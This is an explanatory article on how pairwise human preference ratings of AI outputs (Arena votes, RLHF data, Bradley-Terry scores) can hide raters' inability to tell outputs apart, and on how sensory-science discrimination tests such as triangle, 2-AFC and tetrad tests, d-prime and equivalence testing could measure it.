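# Human preference ratings of AI outputs when raters cannot tell the options apart

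## What does a pairwise preference rating measure?

A pairwise preference rating is a person's answer when asked which of two outputs is better, or which one they prefer. AI developers collect very large numbers of these ratings to rank competing AI systems and train new ones. Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a good poem, has no answer key, and Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that people find it far easier to judge between two answers than to write a good one.

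Both uses assume that the rater noticed a difference between the outputs and preferred one because of it. That is often true, but people nearly always answer when asked to choose, and two outputs can be so alike that hardly anyone could tell them apart. Makers of food and drink have the same problem when they compare recipes. Sensory science, the field that runs their tasting panels, therefore treats whether people can tell two products apart better than chance (discrimination) as a separate question from which one they like. Raters comparing AI outputs are usually asked only which one they like.

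### From a click to a score

The best-known place to make such a comparison is Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two AI models side by side, hiding the models' names until after the vote. The visitor votes for the better answer or keeps chatting until one model seems better. Visitors who can't pick a winner can vote "tie" or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for a comparison rather than a score because a large crowd will not share one grading standard.

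By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Two years later LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, reported more than 5 million monthly users and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms that use its evaluations to improve their models. Votes affect the public leaderboard, and the company also shares some of the feedback with developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

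Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the more direct route from a choice to a model's behaviour. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Engineers then train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, until it gives the higher number to the answer the raters chose. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high numbers. Some rating forms let people state how much better the winner is, but Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. One of Lambert's examples is a ChatGPT screen on which a user had to pick between answers from two test versions. The answers are very close, but either choice would have made one of them the winner.

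### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, leaderboards and reward models mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every option gets a score *r*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of zero gives a 50 percent chance, and the chance approaches 100 percent as the gap widens. Analysts start with the votes and use the formula to find the scores that would make those votes most probable. Arena computes its rankings this way.

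In late 2026 a Google model led Arena's text leaderboard with 1526 points, and a SpaceXAI model was fiftieth with 1471. These points follow the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 55-point lead predicts that raters would choose the top model in about 58 percent of comparisons with the fiftieth (1 / (1 + 10^(−55/400)) ≈ 0.58). The preference margin, the distance between an option's share of choices and 50 percent, is therefore 8 percentage points. Differences further down the leaderboard are smaller still. The model in twentieth place had more than 41,000 votes, but Arena could only place it between 11th and 32nd.

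That 58 percent is an average, and quite different voting patterns could produce it. Voters might slightly prefer the Google model on every prompt. Or they might all prefer it on 16 prompts in 100 and effectively choose at random on the other 84 (16 + 42 = 58). The leaderboard score would be the same in both cases.

What must be true of a rater for the formula to hold? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell it out. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and then picks whichever total is higher, with no chance involved in that last step. The randomness sits entirely in the biases, and the difference between a rater's two biases follows a particular bell-like curve, the logistic distribution. (With a normal distribution instead, one gets the older model of the psychologist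 Louis Thurstone.)

In this model, every rater always prefers one option. The logistic distribution is continuous, so two totals are equal with probability zero, and the model cannot represent a rater who sees no reason to prefer either option. When such raters guess, the fitted scores move closer together, just as they would if the raters had seen every difference and judged the options to be nearly equally good.

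Other assumptions fail too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026)

 lists two. People's preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison. And raters differ from one another. The survey cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of rater a group contains; for that, people have to rank three or more answers.

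A rater's guess matters less on the leaderboard than in reward-model training. Sun and colleagues count 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on the leaderboard, or over 26,000 per model, so guesses that fall evenly on both sides largely cancel out. In reward-model training, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, and only once, so if the rater guessed, that guess is the pair's only label.

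### Perceiving, liking and having to answer

To prefer A in the ordinary sense, a rater has to perceive a difference between A and B and like A more because of it. Perception comes in degrees, which sensory scientists express as d-prime, the perceived distance between two options in units of perceptual noise. A rater can also perceive a difference without caring about it, for example when one summary uses bullet points and the other does not. If the rater perceives no difference or doesn't care about it, but the interface still requires a choice, the rater clicks only because they were asked to.

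The vote total does not show how many raters were guessing. Suppose 60 raters in 100 see no difference and guess, 30 for each side, while the other 40 see a difference and favour A by 30 to 10. A wins with 60 percent. A would also win with 60 percent if all 100 saw the difference and 60 of them preferred A. If the developer swapped A for B, most of the audience in the first case would not notice, and those who did would favour A three to one. In the second case everyone would notice, and opinion would be fairly balanced. Collecting more votes would make the 60 percent estimate more precise but would not show which case is true.

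Survey researchers have faced a version of this problem too. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side the next time, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse proposed that one group held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. On that model, 13 in 20 would mean that six people had an opinion and half of the other 14 repeated their answer by chance. The model fitted the answers almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should provide housing and electrical power, and somewhat less well on other questions. People who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers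 to the same questions about it, which suggests that bad wording was not the main cause of the inconsistency. Researchers now call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data for AI contains non-attitudes too, and cite a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear gap in quality, probably rest on stable preferences. They argue that a richer statistical model of noise would not be enough to handle the rest, because an unsteady preference still carries some information about what the rater values, while a non-attitude carries none, so the two need different treatment. This seems right, and it applies with more force to outputs that people cannot tell apart, since Converse's respondents at least had two distinct policies to consider.

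### Three ways to get 50/50

If 100 raters compare two versions of a chatbot and split 50 to 50, perhaps nobody perceived a difference. In that case, the developer can ship whichever version is cheaper, and collecting more preference votes on these outputs would waste money.

Raters may all have noticed the difference without caring about it. In that case, the cheaper version is still a reasonable choice, but the two aren't interchangeable. Users will notice the switch, and a difference they don't care about in a quick comparison may matter for something raters weren't asked about, such as how long the answer takes to read or whether it is correct.

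Every rater may also have perceived the difference, with tastes divided evenly. Whichever version is chosen, half the users would then get the one they like less, so it may make sense to offer both. Treating this result as "no difference" would be the most serious mistake, because every rater had a preference. Yet the Bradley-Terry model gives the two versions equal scores in all three situations.

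Datasets with several raters per pair can partly separate them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied one such dataset, MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences*. Four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or mark their favourite as slightly or significantly better. After the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference, raters still disagreed about the winner on 39 percent of all pairs. The figure was 24 percent in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and attributed most to taste or vague prompts. For example, one rater might want a long answer and another a short one.

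Disagreement alone is weak evidence that raters have different tastes, because four people tossing coins would all agree only one time in eight. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers on 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, which is stronger evidence because it is hard to explain if they saw no difference. When raters agree on a tie, each may have seen no difference or may have seen one and thought it didn't matter.

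### Why close pairs are common

Some pairs are close because of how people collect the data. Chiang and colleagues steer votes towards models with similar performance, whose rankings are most uncertain. In the training set-up that Sun and colleagues formalise, the rater compares two answers from the same model, the one the developer wants to improve.

AI models also repeat themselves and each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 real requests that have many possible good answers. They asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. When they plotted the 1,250 answers by meaning, the answers formed two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

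They then measured similarity across 100 requests by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the embeddings. In 79 percent of the cases they examined, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers drawn at random from the whole pool, mostly to unrelated requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Those scores help show the scale, but they are not a fair baseline for answers to the same request. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family returned identical sentences when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

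Embedding similarity can miss differences that a reader would notice. Two river metaphors can score as near-duplicates while one is graceful and the other clumsy, and a single wrong digit can ruin an answer without moving its embedding much. So these figures make it likely that raters often face close pairs, but they don't establish how often raters fail to see a difference. Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs, and the judgments were often spread across the available choices. They interpreted the spread as a sign of individual taste, but guessing would produce it too. Raters were asked which answer was better, which didn't test whether they could tell the two apart.

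## Which tests show whether people can tell two outputs apart?

To find out whether people can tell two outputs apart, a researcher needs to ask a question with a correct answer, such as "Two of these three answers come from the same chatbot. Which is the odd one out?" "Which answer do you prefer?" has no correct answer. If raters identify the odd one out more often than guessing would explain, at least some of them perceived a difference at least some of the time, whatever they thought of the answers' quality.

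Sensory scientists have tested whether people can tell two products apart for decades. With the same people and the same two products, one type of test can require about ten times as many trials as another to detect the difference.

### What the rater sees and does

Suppose a developer makes a chatbot's answers sound more formal and wants to know whether users can tell the new version (B) from the old one (A).

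In a two-alternative forced choice, or 2-AFC, the rater reads one answer from each version and picks the more formal one. The correct choice is B. The rater has to choose, so someone who perceives no difference will be right half the time (a guessing probability of 1/2). On screen this looks just like a pairwise preference rating, but a rater's preference can't be scored as right or wrong.

The three-alternative version, 3-AFC, adds a second answer from A. The rater reads all three and again picks the most formal. A rater who guesses will be right one time in three.

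Both tests require the developer to know what the difference is and to name it in a word raters understand. Christensen therefore calls them directional in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*. Developers often don't know what the difference is, because a new round of training may change tone, length and accuracy all at once. A rater asked to judge formality may ignore the other changes. The other forced-choice tests don't tell raters which attribute to judge.

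The triangle test is the best known of these. The rater gets three samples, two of one kind and one of the other, and picks the odd one out on any grounds. The researcher uses all six possible orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB) equally often. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* explains that raters can't answer "no difference", so anyone who is unsure has to guess, with a 1/3 chance of being right.

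In a duo-trio test, the rater first sees a reference, such as an answer from version A. The rater then sees two more answers, one from each version, and decides which matches the reference. A rater who guesses is right half the time. Audio engineers use a similar test called ABX, in which the listener hears two references, A and B, then a recording X that is one of the two, and decides which one it is.

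A tetrad test has four samples, two of each kind. In the unspecified tetrad, the rater sorts them into two pairs. There are three ways to do that, so a guesser is right one time in three. *Raw and Cooked Quality of Gilthead Seabream Fillets* used this version with 36 people who had no experience of sensory testing and sorted four pieces of fish by look, smell and feel. In the specified tetrad, the rater picks the two samples that are stronger in a named attribute, and a guesser is right one time in six.

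In a triangle test of food, the two matching samples can be two cups from the same pot. With text, if the two A answers are exact copies, a rater can compare them letter by letter and spot the odd one by a single comma, which shows very little about whether a reader could tell the chatbots apart. It is better to use two separately generated answers from A and one from B, with fresh answers to many prompts. This makes the task harder, because the two A answers will also differ from each other. Exact copies make more sense for sound, because listeners can't compare recordings symbol by symbol. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026) used them in triangle tests of speech that AI systems had cleaned of noise.

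### Where response bias gets in

The same-different test seems the most natural. The rater gets two samples, which are identical in only some of the trials, and says whether they are the same or different.

Each rater has to decide how different two samples must feel before answering "different". Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, compare this threshold to a yardstick whose length varies between people, and in the same person over time. A cautious rater may clearly perceive a small difference and still answer "same". This tendency to favour one answer regardless of what the rater perceives is called response bias.

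*Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2024) gives a worked example in which raters call 79 of 100 non-identical pairs "different", but also call 73 of 100 identical pairs "different". Only the gap between the two rates is evidence that raters can tell the items apart, and here it is small. The researcher could not have known this without including identical pairs in the test.

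The "A-not-A" test has the same weakness. Raters first get to know A and then classify single samples as A or not A, but they differ in how unlike A a sample must seem before they call it "not A".

Asking raters how sure they are lets the researcher see how correct detections and false alarms rise together as the standard for answering "different" loosens. Someone who answers "different, sure" is applying a stricter standard than someone who answers "different, but guessing". Plotting correct detections against false alarms gives a curve, and for judgments of single samples, the area under it equals the share of correct answers that the same person should get in a 2-AFC. With same-different data, the result also depends on whether raters compare the two samples directly or classify each one separately and then check whether the labels match. Wichchukit and O'Mahony review an experiment in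 which four people each did more than 2,000 same-different tests with weak salt water and purified water. All four people's answers fitted direct comparison, although one of them described doing something else.

Forced choice avoids most of this, because the rater never has to decide how large a difference must be to count. If the researcher balances the order, a rater who always picks the answer on the left will be right as often as one who guesses. Raters do favor some positions over others. Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, had 18 employees of a Dutch poultry research institute smell paper strips in sets of three and pick the odd one. In 108 trials the three strips were secretly identical, and people chose the first strip 47 times, the middle one 26 times and the last one 35 times. Frijters attributed this to the nose getting used to the smell.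 With balanced orders, a habit like this can hide a real difference but can't make raters appear to detect one that doesn't exist.

### Correcting for guessing

If raters get 42 of 100 triangle tests right, how often did they perceive the difference? Many of the 42 must be lucky guesses. The simplest correction treats every trial as one of two kinds. In a share *p_d* of trials the rater perceives the difference and answers correctly. In the rest the rater guesses, and is right with the guessing probability *p_g*. The overall share of correct answers, *p_c*, is then

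$$p_c = p_d + (1 - p_d)\,p_g$$

and solving for *p_d* gives the discrimination share:

$$p_d = \frac{p_c - p_g}{1 - p_g}$$

For the triangle test above, the estimate is (0.42 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 13 percent. If raters score below the guessing probability, which happens by chance, the estimate is zero.

The formula is easy to use and explain, but the same people judging the same products produce different discrimination shares in different tests. A share of 13 percent therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it came from.

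### The d-prime model

D-prime, a measure from signal detection theory, should not depend on which test is used. When someone reads an answer from version A, they form an impression of how formal it is. That impression varies, even for the same text, because attention and memory vary. In the model, these impressions follow a bell curve, and impressions of version B follow another bell curve of the same width, centred slightly higher on the scale. D-prime is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations of either curve.

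In a 2-AFC, the rater picks whichever answer made the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions is also bell-shaped, with an average of *d'* and a standard deviation of √2, since the variation of both impressions goes into it. The rater is right whenever that difference is above zero, so

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A d-prime of zero gives 50 percent. Wichchukit and O'Mahony recommend using this test to get a feel for the scale: a d-prime of 1 means 76 percent correct, 1.5 means 86 percent, 2 means 92 percent and 3 means 98 percent. They treat 1 as a kind of threshold, since it lies about halfway between guessing and perfection.

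For a 3-AFC, the B answer has to make a stronger impression than both A answers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z - d')\,\Phi(z)^2\,dz$$

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. The first term is the chance that B makes an impression of strength *z*, and the squared term is the chance that both A answers make a weaker one. Each of the other tests has its own formula, called its psychometric function. A researcher runs whichever test is practical, then uses its formula to calculate d-prime from the share of correct answers.

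The model also implies that two identical samples will almost never seem exactly the same. People who take triangle tests do often report that all three seem different. Frijters therefore suggested that researchers ask which two samples are most alike instead of asking for the odd one.

### Why the triangle test yields fewer correct answers

A 3-AFC test and a triangle test can give the rater the same three samples, and the guessing probability is 1/3 in both. Yet the same d-prime of about 1 produces 64 correct answers in 100 in the 3-AFC and only 42 in the triangle test.

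The reason is what the rater does with the three impressions. Say the two A answers strike someone as 2 and 5 on a scale of formality, and the B answer as 6. Asked for the most formal answer, the rater picks B and is right. Asked for the odd one out, the same rater sees that 5 and 6 are close together and 2 is far away, picks the first A answer, and is wrong. In a triangle test, it isn't enough for B to stand above the other two. The two A impressions, *x₁* and *x₂*, must also lie closer to each other than either does to the B impression *y*:

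$$|x_1 - x_2| < \min\big(|x_1 - y|,\ |x_2 - y|\big)$$

When the difference is small compared with the noise, the two A impressions are often far apart by chance. A rater who knows the direction of the difference can ignore that gap. The triangle rule does better when B happens to make by far the weakest impression and the rater picks it as the odd one, but this is much rarer.

Before researchers understood this, the gap between the tests looked like a paradox. The correction for guessing gives a discrimination share of 13 percent for the triangle test and 46 percent for the 3-AFC. If these are read as shares of people, a third of the group can't tell the samples apart in the triangle test but can in the 3-AFC, though only the instructions have changed. These people are the "discriminatory nondiscriminators" in the title of another paper by Frijters. The *Obituary* (2022) of Frijters explains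 that the 3-AFC is an easier task because participants already know whether to look for the strongest or the weakest sample.

Frijters's experiment with the paper strips tested this explanation. The same 18 people smelled the same kinds of strips on three occasions, and had to find the odd one, the strongest or the weakest. When one strength was about a third of the other, they found the odd strip in about 56 percent of trials, the strongest in 80 percent and the weakest in 91 percent. Frijters then converted all the scores into d-prime and plotted them against the difference in concentration. The slopes were similar, 3.90 on average for the triangle test and 3.56 for the 3-AFC.

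The strips differed only in strength, and all the formulas so far have placed impressions on a single line, but two chatbot answers can differ in tone, length, structure and accuracy at once. Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*, treat each impression as a point in a space with several dimensions. In a triangle test, the rater still takes the two closest points to be the matching pair. The chance of a correct answer no longer has a simple formula, but they found a fast approximation that cut the time to fit a model of colour perception from 44 minutes to 0.3 seconds.

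At the same d-prime, the triangle test is harder when outputs vary along more dimensions, because random variation in each dimension affects the distances that the rater compares. Converting a triangle score for two essays with the one-dimensional formula will therefore probably give a d-prime that is too low. For text, it seems safest to treat d-prime from a triangle test as a rough estimate.

### How many trials each test needs

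*Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* gives, for each test, the result of 100 trials that corresponds to a d-prime of about 1, along with the variance of that estimate. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so one can calculate how many trials each test needs to estimate d-prime with a standard error of 0.2, or a margin of roughly 0.4 either way.

| Test | Attribute named? | Correct by guessing, of 100 | Correct at d-prime of about 1, of 100 | Discrimination share | Variance of d-prime (100 trials) | Trials for a standard error of 0.2 |
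|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | yes | 50 | 76 | 52% | 0.038 | 94 |
| 3-AFC | yes | 33 | 64 | 46% | 0.028 | 70 |
| Tetrad (unspecified) | no | 33 | 49 | 24% | 0.033 | 82 |
| Triangle | no | 33 | 42 | 13% | 0.099 | 246 |
| Duo-trio | no | 50 | 58 | 16% | 0.114 | 285 |

The same-different test is far less precise in this example. Its variance is 0.272 with 100 identical and 100 non-identical pairs, so it would need about 680 pairs of each kind to reach the same precision.

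However, trials differ in length. If raters have to read every answer, reading takes most of the effort, and the 2-AFC requires the least of it. Its 94 trials involve about 190 answers, compared with roughly 210 for the 3-AFC, 330 for the tetrad, 740 for the triangle test and 855 for the duo-trio. The tetrad's fourth sample can also tire people or overload their memory. Garcia and Ennis (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, found that it reduced the measured difference, but not by enough to cancel the tetrad's advantage over the triangle test. That may not hold for four long chatbot answers, where I expect memory to be a bigger problem than with four sips of juice.

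Bi and Kuesten (2020), in *Review and development of Thurstonian models for the triangle and duo‐trio methods*, also describe paired versions of the triangle and duo-trio tests that are almost as powerful as the tetrad. They recommend these for inspection by eye or hand, where fatigue matters less than in tasting.

Often the aim is only to detect a difference. Christensen calculates that a triangle test needs 297 trials for an 80 percent chance of detecting a d-prime of 0.9. By the approximate formula in the same work, a d-prime of 1 takes about 200 triangle trials but just over 20 trials of 2-AFC. For a d-prime of 0.5, the numbers rise to about 2,700 and 80. Halving the difference requires about four times as many 2-AFC trials and nearly fourteen times as many triangle trials. The triangle test's curve is flat near zero, so a very small difference hardly changes the share of correct answers.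 When two AI outputs are close, it is well worth working out how they might differ and naming that difference.

### Testing for a difference

Guessers sometimes score well by chance, so the researcher has to work out how likely a result would be if everyone were guessing. One of Christensen's examples is a duo-trio test with 20 trials and 15 correct answers. A guesser has a probability of 1/2 of being right on each trial, so all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Of these, 21,700 contain 15 or more correct answers, so the probability of doing at least this well by guessing is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 0.021.

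This is the p-value of an exact binomial test. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so here they would conclude that raters can tell the products apart. With 14 correct answers, the p-value would be 0.058, which is not significant. The calculation for a triangle test is the same, except that a guess is correct with probability 1/3.

In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, 65 people each did six triangle tests comparing a wine made with a wine yeast to one made with a laboratory yeast. They were right in 42 percent of the 390 trials (p < 0.001), almost exactly the score in the table. With only 100 trials, the same score would have been barely significant, with a p-value of about 0.04.

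### Testing for equivalence

A developer who gets 14 correct answers out of 20 has too few trials to rule out luck, but would be wrong to report that people can't tell the products apart. The best estimate of the discrimination share is 40 percent. Christensen calculates that even if the true share were 50 percent, a duo-trio test with 20 trials would miss the difference 38 percent of the time.

A larger study can fail in the same way. At a d-prime of about 1, raters would typically get 76 of 100 trials right in a 2-AFC test, and guessers would do that well about once in ten million attempts. In a duo-trio test, the same raters judging the same outputs would typically get 58 of 100 right, which is not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.067).

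An equivalence test, which sensory scientists also call a similarity test, reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The researcher concludes that it is smaller only if raters give so few correct answers that a difference of that size would rarely produce such a low score.

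Christensen works through a duo-trio test with 100 trials and a limit of one third on the discrimination share. At the limit, raters would be right in two thirds of trials (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3). The probability of 58 or fewer correct answers would then be 0.042, and of 59 or fewer, 0.064, so the study passes only with 58 or fewer. If there is no difference, the study has a 95.6 percent chance of passing. If the true discrimination share is one fifth, still below the limit, the chance falls to 37.7 percent.

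A small study can no longer count as proof that people can't tell two outputs apart. With 20 trials and the same limit, raters would have to get 9 or fewer right, fewer than the 10 expected from guessing. Raters who perceived no difference would do that only 41 percent of the time.

The conclusion then depends on the limit, which can seem stricter than it is. A discrimination share of one third in a duo-trio test corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.5. People with that d-prime who knew what to look for would be right 86 times in 100. The seabream study used a d-prime limit of 1.2, which corresponds to 80 times in 100, because fillets from the same batch vary a good deal. *Unveiling the Aromas and Sensory Evaluation of Hakko Sobacha* set a limit of 20 percent in a triangle test of a fermented buckwheat drink, or a d-prime of about 1.3. These limits may well suit products that people consume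 one at a time, but they would be too loose for two chatbot versions that users will see side by side.

With d-prime and its variance *V*, both tests are short calculations. The first value below has to be large for a difference, and the second has to be well below zero for equivalence within the limit Δ₀:

$$Z_{\text{difference}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{V}} \qquad\qquad Z_{\text{equivalence}} = \frac{d' - \Delta_0}{\sqrt{V}}$$

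*Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* applies both a difference test and an equivalence test to a d-prime of 2.49 with a variance of 0.069. The difference is highly significant (Z = 9.5). The same two samples also pass as equivalent when the limit is set at a d-prime of 3 (Z = −1.96, p = 0.025), although people would tell them apart in about 96% of 2-AFC trials. A limit of 3 allows almost any difference, so a claim of equivalence means little unless the limit is reported with it.

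A result can pass both tests without contradiction when the difference is real but smaller than the limit. A study that fails both, as with 14 correct answers out of 20, was too small to settle either question. A 90 percent confidence interval shows both results at once. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level if the interval lies entirely above zero, and the samples are equivalent at the same level if it lies entirely below the limit.

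Frijters's comparison of the two smell tests has this gap as well. It treated d-prime as the same in both tests because the slopes, 3.90 and 3.56, did not differ significantly. Their standard errors were 0.26 and 0.21, so the true slopes could differ by about a quarter. The result supports the model well enough to explain why scores rose from 56 to 80 or 91 percent, but it doesn't show that the two tests give exactly the same d-prime.

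### Discriminators and guessers

A discrimination share of 13 percent does not necessarily mean that 13 people in 100 can tell the outputs apart and the other 87 are guessing. The study of the buckwheat drink used this reading when it described its limit as the share of the population able to detect a difference. Converse's model of survey answers similarly divided people into those with fixed opinions and those who answered at random.

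Christensen considers this assumption unreasonable in almost every case. Someone who notices a small difference on one trial may miss it on the next. The triangle and 3-AFC figures also show that the supposed number of discriminators changes with the instructions.

Giving each person several trials makes it possible to check whether a few people can always tell the options apart or everyone sometimes can. If 13 percent of the 65 wine tasters could always tell the wines apart, eight or nine of them should have got all six triangle tests right. If all 65 had the same 42 percent chance on every trial, less than one perfect score would be expected in the whole group. The scores came close to the pattern for equal ability, and the researchers concluded that the tasters were about equally skilled.

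The d-prime model assumes that everyone perceives the difference between two outputs with some noise, so whether a rater answers correctly depends on their impressions in that trial. This removes the need to divide raters into discriminators and guessers. The discrimination share can still summarize their judgments, but it does not measure the proportion of people who can tell the outputs apart.

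The basic version of the model gives every rater the same d-prime, which is also unrealistic. A professional editor will probably notice differences between two essays that most readers miss. Linander argues in a doctoral thesis that discrimination tests are often analyzed with methods that are too simple because they ignore individuals, and develops versions of the model that include them. *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination*, a software manual by Christensen and Brockhoff (2023), offers another method, the chance-corrected beta-binomial model. It lets each person's discrimination share vary around an average, never falling below zero, and estimates how much the shares vary across the group.

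Differences between people matter more when testing for equivalence than when testing for a difference. If no one can perceive any difference, everyone has the same guessing probability, so the ordinary binomial test is still valid. An equivalence test starts by assuming a perceptible difference, which some people may perceive much better than others. Christensen warns that researchers using the standard test may then conclude equivalence too easily, and that even a sound result applies only to the average. Suppose one user in ten notices the switch to a new chatbot version every time and the other nine never do. The average discrimination share is 10 percent, which is below a limit of 20 percent, so a large enough study would find the two versions equivalent. The researcher could not discover that group from one trial per person, but would see a cluster of perfect scores if each person did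 ten.

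## Can people tell AI outputs apart when they are tested?

The triangle test uses three samples, two of which should match. *Sensory analysis* (2021), the ISO standard for the test, limits it to homogeneous products, whose samples are all alike, such as juice from one carton. Chatbot answers don't qualify because a chatbot usually words its answer differently each time it gets the same question, so a reader can see that all three differ. In a triangle test on text, the rater therefore has to judge which answer comes from a different source.

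Researchers who overlook this can mistake a difference between particular texts for a difference between chatbots. Suppose someone collects two metaphors about time from chatbot A and one from chatbot B, then asks 200 people which of the three is the odd one out. If A happened to write about rivers both times and B about a weaver, nearly everyone will pick B's. The result will be highly significant even if B writes about rivers just as often as A does. In *Guidelines for Consumer Testing* from ESN, a network of sensory research institutes, Fiorella Sinesio warns that triangle tests, which use this format, often give false significant results when a food's ingredients vary.

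Using new answers in every trial prevents this. If the two chatbots write alike, B's answer will then stand out no more often than either of A's. So the number of different trios matters, as well as the number of raters.

### What the adapted test measures

Take readers who judge how formal each answer seems. Their impressions now vary for two reasons. Perception is noisy, with a standard deviation of σ_p, and a chatbot's answers differ in formality from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of σ_s. If Δ is the gap between the two chatbots' average formality, then

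$$d'_{\text{source}} = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_s^2}}$$

Suppose the gap between two chatbots' average formality is as large as the raters' perceptual noise, and that this noise stays the same throughout. If each chatbot's answers were always equally formal, d-prime would be 1 and raters would get 42 of 100 triangle tests right. If the answers vary in formality as much as perception does, d-prime falls to 0.71 and raters get 38 right. If the answers vary twice as much as perception, raters get 35 right, close to the 33 expected from guessing.

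A low score can mean that readers miss the differences between answers, or that they see the differences but the two chatbots' answers overlap. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who wants to know whether users would notice a switch, because users see the same variation in answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) addresses a similar problem in software, which is how to check which model an online service is really running. It tests whether two collections of outputs could have come from the same distribution. A triangle test with new samples does this using human perception.

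*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to the same prompts from five chatbots. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, two answers from the same chatbot scored 0.66 on average, and answers from different chatbots scored 0.50. Readers would therefore have some basis for telling chatbots apart, but they would also see many differences between answers from the same chatbot.

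### Choosing prompts and samples

All three answers in a trial should respond to the same prompt, or raters may sort them by topic. The prompts should be a random sample of what users ask, because the score is an average over them. A test with prompts picked to bring out a difference can show that people are able to notice it, but will overestimate how often they do.

Testers also have to decide whether to keep each chatbot's formatting. If only one chatbot uses bullet points, raters may be able to tell the two apart without reading the text. A developer about to release the new version should keep the bullet points, since users will see them. A researcher interested in the writing should ask both chatbots for plain text, though other differences would remain. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained software to recognise which of four models had written a text, and its accuracy fell only from 96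 to 91 percent with plain text.

Sinesio recommends a different method for variable foods that measures how much the product normally varies. Tasters rate how different the new product seems from each of two batches of the old one, and how different the two old batches seem from each other. The new product counts as different only if tasters rate it as further from the old batches than those batches are from each other. Pecore, Stoer and colleagues (2006) introduced this design in *Degree of difference testing* because the earlier version used only one old batch and, depending on the batch, could miss a new product outside the normal range.

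Comparing chatbots requires the fullest version of the test in the ESN guidelines, because the new chatbot's answers vary as well. This version takes two answers from each chatbot and compares all six possible pairs. Raters may disagree about what counts as "very different", but each rater applies the same standard to the baseline pairs as to the others, so much of that disagreement cancels out.

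BSI's *Sensory analysis methodology: A not A test* recommends the A-not-A test for samples that are hard to repeat exactly. The test also requires less reading per trial, but the standard rules out using it to show that two products are interchangeable.

### Speech with the noise removed

Jepsen and Jensen avoided the sampling problem in their triangle tests of speech by making the two matching clips exact copies. They ran 45 utterances through four noise-removal systems and used four-second clips of equal loudness. Listeners compared the systems with each other and with the original clean recordings, in ten possible pairings. Each utterance appeared in three of these pairings, giving 135 combinations of utterance and pairing. Each of the 92 volunteers passed a headphone check and was assigned 30 triangle tests, all with different utterances.

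Raters found the odd clip in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70 percent. Correcting for guessing gives a discrimination share of (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 55 percent. The 70 percent score corresponds to a d-prime of about 2.5.

Listeners scored above chance on every pairing, but some pairings were much harder to tell apart than others. The average score was 56 percent for two AI systems, MambAttention and MeanFlowSE, and 83 percent for a third system, StoRM, against clean speech. After correcting for guessing, listeners heard the difference in about a third of trials for the first pairing and three quarters for the second.

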